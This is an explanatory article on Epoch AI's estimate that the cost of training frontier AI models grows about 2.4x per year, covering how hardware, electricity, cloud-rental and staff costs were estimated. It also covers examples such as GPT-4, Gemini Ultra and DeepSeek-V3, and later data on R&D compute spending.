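# The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models: Epoch AI's estimate of 2.4x growth per year

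## What the study measured and how it found 2.4x growth

The cost of training the most compute-intensive AI models has grown about 2.4x per year since 2016. At that rate, it doubles in a little over nine months and grows roughly a thousandfold in eight years. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, reached this figure by estimating the training cost of each of several dozen models and fitting a growth trend to the results. Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and David Owen worked on the study at Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models and hardware. Their co-authors, Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej, were at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The institute's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, supported the study with a grant.

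The growth rate matters because computing power has been a main source of progress in AI. In an article on training compute up to May 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the last decade's improvement in language models to larger scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. If scale remains as important, similar progress will require training spending that more than doubles every year. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only a few large organisations will keep up, and that even those will struggle to raise the money unless investors believe the returns justify it. If the trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

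### Training runs and three ways to price them

A training run is the computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a large body of data. The 2.4x figure covers only the final training run, which produces the released model, not the experiments and failed attempts before it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

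Developers spread this arithmetic over thousands of accelerator chips working in parallel. An accelerator chip is a processor built for AI arithmetic, either a GPU (mostly sold by NVIDIA) or a TPU (made for Google's own use). A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour.

The cost of a training run can be measured in three ways. Acquisition cost is the up-front price of all the chips, servers and networking the run needs. Amortized cost is the part of that hardware's value that the run uses up, since the owner can use the same chips for other work afterwards. A run of a few weeks uses up only a few percent of the value, so acquisition cost can be more than ten times amortized cost. Cloud-price cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the rate a cloud company charges to rent the chip. The 2.4x figure is the yearly growth in the study's main measure, which is amortized cost plus electricity.

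### Which models count as frontier models

"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" starts from Epoch's database of notable models, which then held 796 entries. A model counts as notable if it set a new record on a recognised benchmark, drew at least a thousand citations, reached a million monthly users or had comparable historical importance. Because many notable models used little computing even by the standards of their day, the study narrowed the list to 276 models, and then to the 41 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. The study treats these 41 as frontier models, and they cover the period from October 2015 to the end of 2023.

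Each model is ranked against those released up to that point, so it stays in the sample even if bigger ones soon overtake it, and the threshold for entry rises over time. The rule also groups systems that have little in common beyond their scale. In a later table of the same cost series, Epoch AI lists a Google translation system and two image classifiers from 2016, the Go-playing AlphaGo Zero from 2017, and language models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

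Many of the compute figures behind the ranking are estimates. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels a record "confident" if it should be right within a factor of three, "likely" if within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if within a factor of thirty. Some models are missing because Epoch had no basis for an estimate. A secretive developer could also have trained a frontier model that never entered the sample.

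### Fitting the growth rate

With a cost and a date for each model, the authors found the growth rate by log-linear regression. Picture a chart with dates along the bottom and cost up the side, where each step up the side multiplies the cost by ten instead of adding a fixed sum. On such a chart, anything that grows by a constant factor every year forms a straight line. The regression picks the line that passes closest to the points, in the sense that it makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps as small as possible. In symbols:

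log₁₀(cost) = a + b × (date in years)

Here a sets the height of the line and b is its slope, so cost grows by a factor of 10^b each year. A growth rate of 2.4x per year corresponds to a slope of about 0.38.

The 90% interval around the estimate runs from 2.0x to 2.9x per year. It reflects the uncertainty in fitting a slope to a limited number of scattered points. The gap between its ends compounds to a large difference over eight years, from about 250-fold growth at 2.0x per year to about 5,000-fold at 2.9x.

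The points scatter widely around the trend, so it describes how the group as a whole moved fairly well but is a poor guide to the cost of any single model. The regression has an R-squared of 0.58, so the date accounts for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and other differences between models account for the rest. By Epoch AI's figures, for example, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost about $4,000 to train in February 2019, while OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, cost about $4 million that December. OpenAI Five used about 35 times as much compute, which explains only a small part of the thousandfold difference in cost.

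Cloud prices give nearly the same growth rate, 2.5x per year, although the costs themselves are about twice as high on average. Doubling every model's cost raises the whole line on the logarithmic chart without changing its slope. For the same reason, the growth rate is more certain than the individual costs, some of which could be wrong by a factor of three or more. An error can change the slope if it grows or shrinks over the years, or if it affects a kind of hardware more common at one end of the period.

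When Epoch AI left out models trained on Google's TPUs, growth rose to about 3x per year, roughly the upper end of the main interval. Google did not sell TPUs during the period, so Epoch AI had to estimate what each chip cost Google. Growth may be higher without these models because their estimated costs are low. Among 2023 models, for example, Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at $30 million and GPT-4 at $40 million, though Gemini took more than twice as much compute. Google may train that cheaply because it pays no NVIDIA profit margin on its own chips, or the estimate may be too low. For a developer that buys from NVIDIA, 3x is arguably the more relevant figure.

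The definition of a frontier model makes less difference, with one exception. The slope stays similar when the sample is the top three, five or twenty models by compute instead of the top ten. It becomes flatter when the sample is the 20% of models furthest above the long-run compute trend. The lower limit of that sample barely rises over time, which excludes many early models, some of them very cheap. (Epoch AI's table lists PolyNet, an image classifier from November 2016, at about $600.) Epoch AI preferred the top-ten rule because it depends only on whether the database contains the largest models, while a rule based on distance from the trend also depends on which smaller models are in the database.

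The estimate also did not change when the paper was revised. The first version, which Cottier and colleagues released in June 2024, used 45 models and reported a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x, with growth of 2.6x using cloud prices. The February 2025 revision uses 41 models and adds Tamay Besiroglu as an author. Its interval is narrower because it is a 90% interval; the implied standard error on a logarithmic scale is about the same in both versions.

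Cottier's earlier study, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023), found faster growth, about 0.5 orders of magnitude (3.2x) per year, across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Cottier combined compute estimates with general data on how much GPU computing a dollar buys. The later study bases its estimates on the specific chips used to train each model, and covers a shorter period and fewer models.

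### Why cost grew more slowly than compute

Training compute has grown much faster than its cost. Epoch AI recommends 4x to 5x per year as a summary of recent growth. For frontier models, under the same top-ten definition, it found growth of 4.2x per year after 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. That fit excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used so much compute for their time that they skew the trend. Including them lowers the estimate of recent growth to 3.3x per year.

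Epoch AI estimates that from GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023), training compute rose nearly 70-fold while training cost rose 20-fold, from about $2 million to about $40 million.

Training costs have grown more slowly than compute mainly because a dollar buys more computing every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that price-performance, the number of operations per dollar, improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. That is about 1.4x per year, or a doubling every 2.1 years. If compute grows 4.2x per year and each operation gets 1.4x cheaper, cost should grow about 3.0x. The study found 2.4x, so cheaper computing leaves a further saving of about 1.25x per year unexplained. Over eight years, that saving would compound to roughly a factor of six.

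Shorter number formats could plausibly supply it. The 1.4x rate is for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Since about 2016, chipmakers have increasingly supported shorter formats, along with circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, which makes up most of AI training. Shorter numbers need less memory and less chip area per operation, and models generally tolerate the loss of precision. Epoch AI found that 16-bit arithmetic on these circuits runs about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. For other formats, average gains ranged from about 5x for a shortened version of the 32-bit format to 13x or more for 8-bit and 4-bit integers, though training often needs more precision than those integers allow. A developer that switches format gets this gain once, on top of the steady improvement in chips.

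An eightfold gain is fairly close to a sixfold gap, but the comparison is rough. The compute trend starts in 2018 and the cost trend in 2015, and the intervals around both are wide. If costs grew 2.9x per year, the top of the interval, there would be almost no gap left to attribute to number formats.

Chip-hours also help explain why cost grew more slowly than compute. Epoch AI found that since 2018, the number of chips per frontier training run grew about 1.7x per year, the length of runs 1.5x, and the speed of each chip 1.4x. Developers pay for chips and hours, which together grew about 2.6x per year, close to the growth in cost under either pricing method. An hour on a newer chip seems to have cost about as much as an hour on its slower predecessor. The three rates multiply to somewhat less than the 4.2x total growth in compute because Epoch did not know every quantity for every model.

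Epoch AI's more recent estimates show faster growth in compute, training costs and hardware performance per dollar. According to its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, compute for frontier language models has grown 5x per year since 2020 and training costs have grown 3.5x per year. From chip sales between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI calculated that performance per dollar, adjusted for number format, rose 49% per year (90% interval 36% to 66%). It rose about 6% per year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. These rates are reasonably consistent, since dividing the 5x growth in compute by the 1.49x growth in performance per dollar gives cost growth of about 3.4x.

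Epoch AI still gives the 2.4x estimate on the page for its cost series, which includes models up to July 2025, so the dashboard's 3.5x figure does not simply replace it. The 3.5x figure appears beside a compute trend that covers only language models and begins in 2020. The 2.4x trend starts several years earlier and also includes image classifiers and game-playing systems, so part of the difference probably comes from the choice of models and dates.

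## How the hardware and electricity of a training run are priced

Every cost on the trend line is an estimate, because developers rarely publish what they paid for a training run. Cottier and colleagues started with the purchase price of the chips, added the cost of the rest of the cluster, worked out how much of that value the run used up, and then added electricity. GPT-4 is a convenient example because there are outside reports of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long.

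### From the price of a chip to the price of a cluster

An accelerator chip sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and links to the neighbouring chips. A large run also needs a network to connect thousands of servers. For NVIDIA GPUs, the authors took the earliest price they could find for the chip and applied two mark-ups:

Acquisition cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server, including the manufacturer's margin. It comes from comparing the price of NVIDIA's eight-chip DGX servers with the price of eight separate chips. The ratio was 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. Epoch AI used these ratios for those three chips and the average for all others. If it had a price for the whole server, it divided that price by eight instead of applying a ratio.

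The factor of 1.23 accounts for networking between servers. Networking makes up an estimated 19% of a cluster's cost, based on NVIDIA's reference design for a cluster of H100 chips. The servers make up the other 81%, so the whole cluster costs 1/0.81, or about 1.23, times as much as the servers alone. The 19% figure is near the top of the 10% to 20% range that a hardware expert consulted for the paper suggested for A100 clusters.

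OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s, which cost about $15,000 each in 2020, or about $30,600 with the mark-ups. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, enough for roughly 26,000 chips at the marked-up price. LongPort (2023), a brokerage's news service, reported a slightly lower count of about 25,000, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reported about 20,000. With 20,000 chips, the hardware would have cost a little over $600 million.

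### How much of the hardware's value a run uses up

To calculate the amortized cost, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* assumes that hardware loses value because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. It sets the rate of loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, the long-run improvement in GPU price-performance, so hardware keeps 10^(−0.14), or about 72%, of its value each year.

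"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" leaves out the cost of hardware failures. It bases this choice on BLOOM, an open language model that the research collaboration BigScience trained on 384 A100s, with one or two chip failures a week. Even if two chips had failed permanently every week, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years, and NVIDIA's warranty covers defects.

Some of the value disappears before training begins:

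Value at start = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

The run then uses up part of what remains:

Amortized cost ≈ value at start per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32, the yearly rate at which the hardware is losing value when the run starts. The formula applies this rate to the whole run, although the loss actually slows over time. This makes little difference for runs of a few months. Over a full year, the formula gives a loss of 32%, compared with 28% when the slowing is included.

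The formula uses chip-hours because Epoch AI could estimate them for more models than it could the number of chips or the length of the run. When a developer had not published chip-hours, Epoch AI could calculate them by dividing the training compute by the actual speed of each chip during the run.

For GPT-4, the hardware's age is counted from August 2020, 90 days after NVIDIA released the A100, to allow for delivery. OpenAI finished training in August 2022. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI's Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, both say the run lasted 90 to 100 days. A 95-day run would have started in May 2022, when the hardware was about 1.75 years old.

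| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | about 26,000 chips × $30,600 | $800 million |
| Value when training starts | $800 million × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) | $455 million |
| Value used up in 95 days | $455 million × (95/365) × 0.32 | $38 million |
| Electricity | about 40 million kWh × $0.08 | $3 million |
| Total | | $41 million |

The total is close to the published figure of $40 million. It leaves out the $345 million of value that the hardware lost before training started. Leaving this out is reasonable if the owner used the chips for other work in the meantime or bought them later at a lower price.

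However, A100 prices fell more slowly than the formula implies. In the study's price data, a new A100 cost $12,500 in 2022, 17% less than in 2020, while the formula takes off 43%. If the calculation started from the 2022 price and was otherwise unchanged, it would show the run using up about $56 million of hardware value.

The choice of depreciation rate has a modest effect on the estimated cost. Faster depreciation means that a run uses up a larger share of the hardware's value, but also that the hardware is worth less when the run begins. Epoch AI tested both ends of the 90% interval around the 0.14 rate. Costs fell by 15% on average at 0.10 and rose by 10% at 0.18.

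Epoch AI also tried a rate of 0.3 orders of magnitude per year, based on NVIDIA's claim that a single GPU had become a thousand times faster at running models over a decade. That raised costs by 30% on average. The effect is smaller for GPT-4. Its hardware would be worth only $239 million at the start of the run, and the run would use up $43 million of that value instead of $38 million. None of the rates tried significantly changed the growth trend.

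More recent data also support a rate in this range. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016, an improvement of around 0.17 orders of magnitude per year.

### Electricity and power

The energy formula multiplies the electricity a run consumes by its price:

Energy cost = price per kWh × TDP × average share of TDP × PUE × chip-hours

TDP, or thermal design power, is roughly the most power the hardware draws under sustained load. "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" uses the TDP of the whole server, divided among its chips. Hardware seldom runs at that limit, so the paper assumes an average draw of 75% of TDP for GPUs and 43% for TPUs. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of all the power a data center draws to the power that reaches its computers, so it accounts for cooling and distribution losses. The paper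 uses a PUE of 1.1 for the largest technology companies and 1.25 for everyone else. It prices electricity at the average US industrial rate in the year the developer published the model.

NVIDIA rates its eight-chip A100 server at up to 6.5 kW, or about 0.8 kW per chip. Multiplying that by 75%, by 1.1 and by GPT-4's 59 million chip-hours gives about 40 million kWh, which costs about $3 million at 8 cents per kWh.

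On average across the frontier models, chips make up 44% of the cost, other server parts 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. The split between the three kinds of hardware mostly follows from the mark-ups, which are nearly the same for every model, so its accuracy depends on the three server prices and one reference design behind them. The energy share is based on more specific information about each model's chips and chip-hours.

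Electricity is a small part of the cost, but a developer still has to find a site that can supply enough power. Cottier and colleagues estimated the power capacity each run needed by multiplying the number of chips by their TDP and the PUE. The required capacity grew 2.2x per year (90% interval 1.9x to 2.6x), reaching about 35 MW for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Extending that trend, they projected that a run would draw 1 GW in 2028.

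At least one data center has already reached that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing hardware at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. An operator can divide a site among many jobs, so no single run has necessarily used a gigawatt. But the projection looks reasonable, and perhaps a little slow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3x per year, which is nearly the same rate as in the study.

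### Estimating what a TPU costs Google

Because Google did not sell TPUs at the time, "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" makes a low and a high estimate for each version and combines them.

The low estimate is a manufacturing cost. Epoch AI started with the cost of making an H100 and its share of a cluster, about $8,665. It scaled this by the TPU's speed relative to the H100, adjusted for the fact that computing was more expensive when the TPU came out, and then removed the server's part of the cost. For TPU v4, which has 28% of the H100's performance and appeared in 2021, this gives about $2,200 per chip. This is probably too low because it leaves out research and development, Google's smaller production volume and the cost of designing the chips with its partner Broadcom.

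The high estimate is the price of an NVIDIA GPU with equivalent performance, about $12,100 for TPU v4. It is probably too high, since it includes NVIDIA's profit. "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" uses the geometric mean of the high and low estimates (the square root of their product), which is about $5,200. The means for the other TPU versions are also between $5,000 and $5,500. Because the high and low estimates differ by a factor of five or six, the true cost could be far from the mean.

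Google has since begun to sell TPUs (Ghoshal, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, July 2026). According to LongPort's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, Broadcom was to sell Anthropic about 400,000 of the newer TPU v7 chips for about $10 billion, or about $25,000 each. This price is a poor guide to what the older chips would sell for, because TPU v7 is much faster and the price includes the seller's margin. Epoch AI still works out TPU prices from production costs when it estimates chip sales.

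### Pricing the same run at cloud rates

The cloud-price method replaces all these steps with a single rental rate per chip-hour. Epoch AI chose each model's rate from a set of 90 rental prices, looking for the right chip, the most likely cloud company (Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, Google Cloud for Google's own labs) and the nearest date. If there was no exact match, it used a similar chip or another date. By default it took the hourly rate for a three-year commitment, even for runs that lasted only a few months. When it asked cloud companies for quotes, it found that customers could negotiate prices well below the public ones, and the three-year rate seemed closest to what a developer would be offered.

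Costs estimated from cloud rental prices are about twice the amortized costs, partly because rental prices also cover the building, its staff, the hours when nobody rents the chips and the cloud company's profit. Developers of frontier models usually own their hardware or have private agreements, so the public price probably overstates what they pay.

Stanford's 2024 AI Index used cloud prices. It estimated the cost of GPT-4 at over $78 million, according to the data-visualisation site Voronoi, and that of Gemini Ultra at $191 million, according to AltIndex's *AI Model Training Cost Have Skyrocketed by more than 4,300% Since 2020*. Gemini Ultra therefore looks far more expensive than GPT-4 at cloud prices, even though its amortized cost is lower ($30 million against $40 million).

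The $78 million figure for training GPT-4 is about twice the amortized cost, which is the usual ratio. Over 59 million chip-hours, it comes to about $1.30 an hour, compared with an amortized cost of about 70 cents an hour including electricity. LongPort's report gives a figure between the two, $63 million, for the same run.

The cloud estimate for Gemini Ultra is more than six times the amortized estimate because the estimated cost of a TPU is so low. With the server and networking mark-ups, a TPU v4 costs about $10,400, a third of the figure for an A100, although it is nearly as fast. The amortized estimate is meant to capture what the run cost Google. The cloud estimate is closer to what Google would have charged somebody else for the same computing, so it is a better guide to what a developer without its own chips would have had to spend.

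Cloud prices are also useful when little other information is available. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about training compute. It therefore estimated the cost by multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours they ran and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour.

### How close the estimates come to reported costs

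Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with independent cost figures for only two models, one of which was BLOOM. BigScience used about 1.16 million A100-hours to train it, under a €3 million grant that also covered smaller models and experiments. The final run used 37% of the project's energy. If it also used 37% of the grant, it cost about $1.2 million. The study's amortized estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million is too low, but closer than its cloud estimate of $2 million.

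The other was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Meta's training log records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $700,000 was 65% too low. The hourly rate in the log is approximate, which may explain some of the difference.

These checks give modest support to the method. The estimates have the right order of magnitude, but the amortized cost was too low both times. That could be partly because an hourly rate or a grant may cover more than hardware depreciation. Both models also used NVIDIA chips and cost far less than GPT-4, so the comparisons don't test the method on TPUs or on the largest runs.

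*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* also estimates the uncertainty by simulation. The simulation repeatedly draws each input at random from a range, such as 1.3x to 2.1x for the server mark-up, and recalculates the cost. The 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. The largest sources of error are the number of chip-hours, which may be off by a factor of three, and the price of the chip, which may be off by a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs.

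Applying these ranges to the published figures gives about $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra. The two results overlap almost entirely, so they are too imprecise to show which run cost more. Acquisition costs for GPUs are more certain, at 0.5 to 2 times the estimate, because they do not depend on chip-hours or depreciation.

### Costs outside the servers

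The method leaves out the data center building and its power equipment, maintenance and on-site staff. It also excludes interest on money borrowed to buy hardware and the cost of acquiring training data.

A later Epoch AI model indicates how much the omitted physical costs matter. In May 2026, Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier estimated the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center in the United States, filled with NVIDIA GB200 servers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises their estimate as $38 billion to build and equip the site and $0.9 billion a year to operate it. The total is about $8.5 billion a year when the up-front spending is spread over the life of the equipment.

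金融界's *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), a Chinese news chart based on Epoch AI's data, breaks down the annual cost of building and running a data centre. The items that Cottier and colleagues counted make up 80% of the total: servers ($5.02 billion), networking ($1.17 billion) and energy ($594 million). Most of the other 20% is the facility itself, at $1.39 billion. The rest is taxes ($143 million), maintenance ($120 million), labour ($40 million) and land ($13 million). Including these other items would therefore raise the cost of a run by about a quarter.

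Buildings account for a larger share of the cost when a company has to pay for them up front than they do of the yearly cost, because a building outlasts several generations of servers. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI put the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $14 billion, nearly a third, was for things other than computing hardware.

Michael and Cottier also included the cost of capital. They converted each purchase into a constant yearly payment that covers the price and a return for investors over the life of the equipment. According to Epoch AI, that payment is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking and 13% for facilities. At 24% a year, 95 days of GPT-4's $800 million cluster would cost about $50 million, compared with $38 million under the study's formula. The figure is higher partly because it includes the return to investors and partly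 because the payment does not shrink as the hardware ages.

Adding electricity and another quarter for the facility and other items would bring GPT-4's cost to about $67 million. The figure is rough because it applies the proportions of a 2026 data center to a 2022 run, but it closes most of the gap between the amortized cost and the AI Index's $78 million.

The assumed life of the hardware affects the data center's annual cost more than the building does. In Michael and Cottier's model, the data center costs about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

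## Staff, experiments and the full cost of developing a model

Before the final training run, developers spend a long time testing ideas on smaller models and restarting failed runs, and they pay the staff who do this work. Cottier and colleagues estimated these costs for four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They covered only four because the method takes more time and needs a list of each model's contributors.

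*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* first scales up the chip-hours of the final run to cover the rest of development, and prices the hardware and electricity on the same amortized basis as before. It then adds the cost of the researchers, engineers and managers.

### How much computing goes into experiments

The study assumes that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the experiments, failed attempts, evaluations and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) together use slightly more compute than the final run.

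The lowest figure for compute used beyond the final training run comes from GPT-3, where OpenAI's smaller versions of the model took about 14% as much compute as the largest one. The true overhead was almost certainly higher, since this figure leaves out failures and all other experiments. For BLOOM, smaller models took about 63% of the total compute, so the total was about 2.7 times the final run. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. One estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure found that experiments used half as much computing as training. This implies that total compute was at least 1.5 times that of the final runs, because "training" there includes retraining and some tuning of settings.

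These cases support a median of about 2. The upper limit of 4 reflects a judgement that some developers need several large experiments before a final run. The evidence may be a poor guide to GPT-4. OPT-175B was an attempt to replicate GPT-3, and a team that already knows a design works presumably needs fewer experiments than one trying something new.

### What the staff cost

The staff estimate multiplies four numbers:

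Staff cost = contributors × share of working time × yearly pay × years of development

OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4. Many people on such a list work on the model for only part of their time, so the study assumes a median of 20% of a full-time job. Median pay is $330,000 a year, including equity (shares in the company), payroll taxes and benefits. It comes from two websites that collect salary data, one of which supplied figures for Google software engineers and the other for AI staff across many companies. For GPT-4, this gives:

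284 × 0.20 × $330,000 ≈ $19 million a year

That is equivalent to 57 full-time employees. The share of working time is little more than a guess, and the study's range is 5% to 80%. At median pay, 5% would mean 14 full-time employees costing a total of $5 million a year, and 80% would mean 227 employees costing $75 million.

The pay estimate is also uncertain, ranging from $210,000 to $690,000, and the median is probably too low for a model developed today. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year.

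Staff account for 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models, hardware for 47% to 64% and electricity for 2% to 6%. Excluding equity lowers the staff share to between 19% and 33%. It changed little from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Because they studied only four models, Cottier and colleagues warned against assuming that the share will stay the same.

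The 49% staff share is for Gemini Ultra, and it is probably too high. Google listed 941 contributors, more than three times as many as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The study assigned different workloads to different roles, and assumed that the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors" spent a median of about 1% of their time on the model. Even so, it may have counted too much work. The hardware cost is also doubtful, because the study's estimate of what a TPU costs Google is so low. If the hardware cost twice as much as estimated, the staff share would fall to about a third.

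OpenAI's total spending on staff provides a rough check on the GPT-4 figure. According to the technology news site TweakTown, Fortune magazine estimated that OpenAI spent about $89 million on staff in 2022, along with $416 million on computing and data. The $19 million a year for GPT-4 would be about a fifth of that payroll. This is plausible for a company that was also working on other products, but it does little to test the assumption that each contributor spent 20% of their time on the model.

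### What a model's price includes

The cost of GPT-4 varies several-fold depending on what is counted:

| Costs included | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run: amortized hardware and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud prices | $78 million |
| Amortized hardware for the whole development | $90 million |
| Whole development, with electricity and staff | about $140 million to $190 million |

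The last row is calculated from the study's shares. If $90 million of hardware is 47% to 64% of the total, the total is $141 million to $191 million. GPT-4's total is probably near the lower end, since the 47% share appears to be Gemini Ultra's.

At an event at MIT, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million. He said it had cost more and did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman put the training cost at "more than" $100 million.

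Altman's answer fits the study's estimate well if he meant the whole development of the model. If he meant only the final training run, the central estimate of $40 million is too low by a factor of at least 2.5, though that is still within the estimate's wide error range. His answer is therefore not enough to tell which estimate is right.

The Chinese company DeepSeek was much more specific about DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Almost all of this, $5.328 million, went on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. This took less than two months on 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text the model can handle cost $238,000, and post-training, which shapes how it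 answers users, cost $10,000.

DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see what difference it makes. It also excludes staff costs. DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models to teach V3 to reason, and the figure probably excludes the cost of developing that model too.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million should therefore be compared with GPT-4's $78 million, which is also for a final run at rental prices. By that measure, V3's final run cost about one-fourteenth as much. Comparing V3 with Altman's figure could exaggerate the difference, because his figure may include the experiments. If the study's median multiplier of 2.2 applied to V3, the computing for its whole development would have cost about $12 million.

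*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, criticises reducing training to a single dollar figure, citing DeepSeek-V3 as an example. At $2 per H100-hour, training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost $2.75 million, but that is largely the cost of applying a finished recipe. Finding good settings takes further runs. For one stage of post-training, the team tried four learning rates (how much the model changes at each step) in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At the same hourly price, that test would cost about $74,000, more than seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training.

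### Final runs as a share of R&D compute

Another way to estimate how much computing goes into experiments is to use company accounts. R&D compute is all the computing a company uses to develop models, including experiments, data generation, unreleased models and final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending on final runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

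For OpenAI, Epoch AI used press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which would put OpenAI's actual research compute spending in 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. The final training run's share of the total would be about 12% without that adjustment and 8% with a three-year period, so the assumption has little effect on the result. A bigger weakness is that the reports came from documents shown to investors in September 2024, which relied on projections for the rest of the year.

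Epoch AI then estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. This period starts a quarter late because models are released some time after they are trained. The models included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and several reasoning models. Epoch AI put the cost of the final training runs at about $500 million. The estimates for some models are very uncertain, and the range for Sora Turbo's training compute spans a factor of 100.

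MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, so their R&D compute spending is better documented. Over twelve months it was $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each company's released models into dollars:

Cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

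Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. The estimate assumes 15% to 35% utilization for most training and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also assumes a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the final runs of the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%. This is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo.

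Taken at face value, the shares imply that R&D compute spending was about 10 times the cost of final runs at OpenAI, 8 times at Z.ai and 4.4 times at MiniMax, all above the study's range of 1.2x to 4x. But a company's total covers more than the development of one model. It includes basic research that helps many models, models the company never releases, and experiments for later models. Those later models may account for much of the spending when a company is growing quickly.

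Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because jobs fail or researchers stop to debug them. A dollar spent on experiments therefore usually buys fewer operations than one spent on final training, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

A multiplier of ten looks too high for GPT-4. At cloud prices it would imply $780 million of computing, whereas Fortune estimated that OpenAI spent $416 million on computing and data for all purposes in 2022, although some of GPT-4's development fell outside that year. The newer evidence still suggests that 2.2 is on the low side for a leading developer today, and that the cost of the final training run is becoming a poor guide to the cost of staying at the frontier.

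### What AI companies spent in 2025

Epoch AI has also broken down the total 2025 spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Inference compute is the computing used to run finished models for customers.

| | Anthropic (full year) | MiniMax (January to September) | Z.ai (January to June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
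| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
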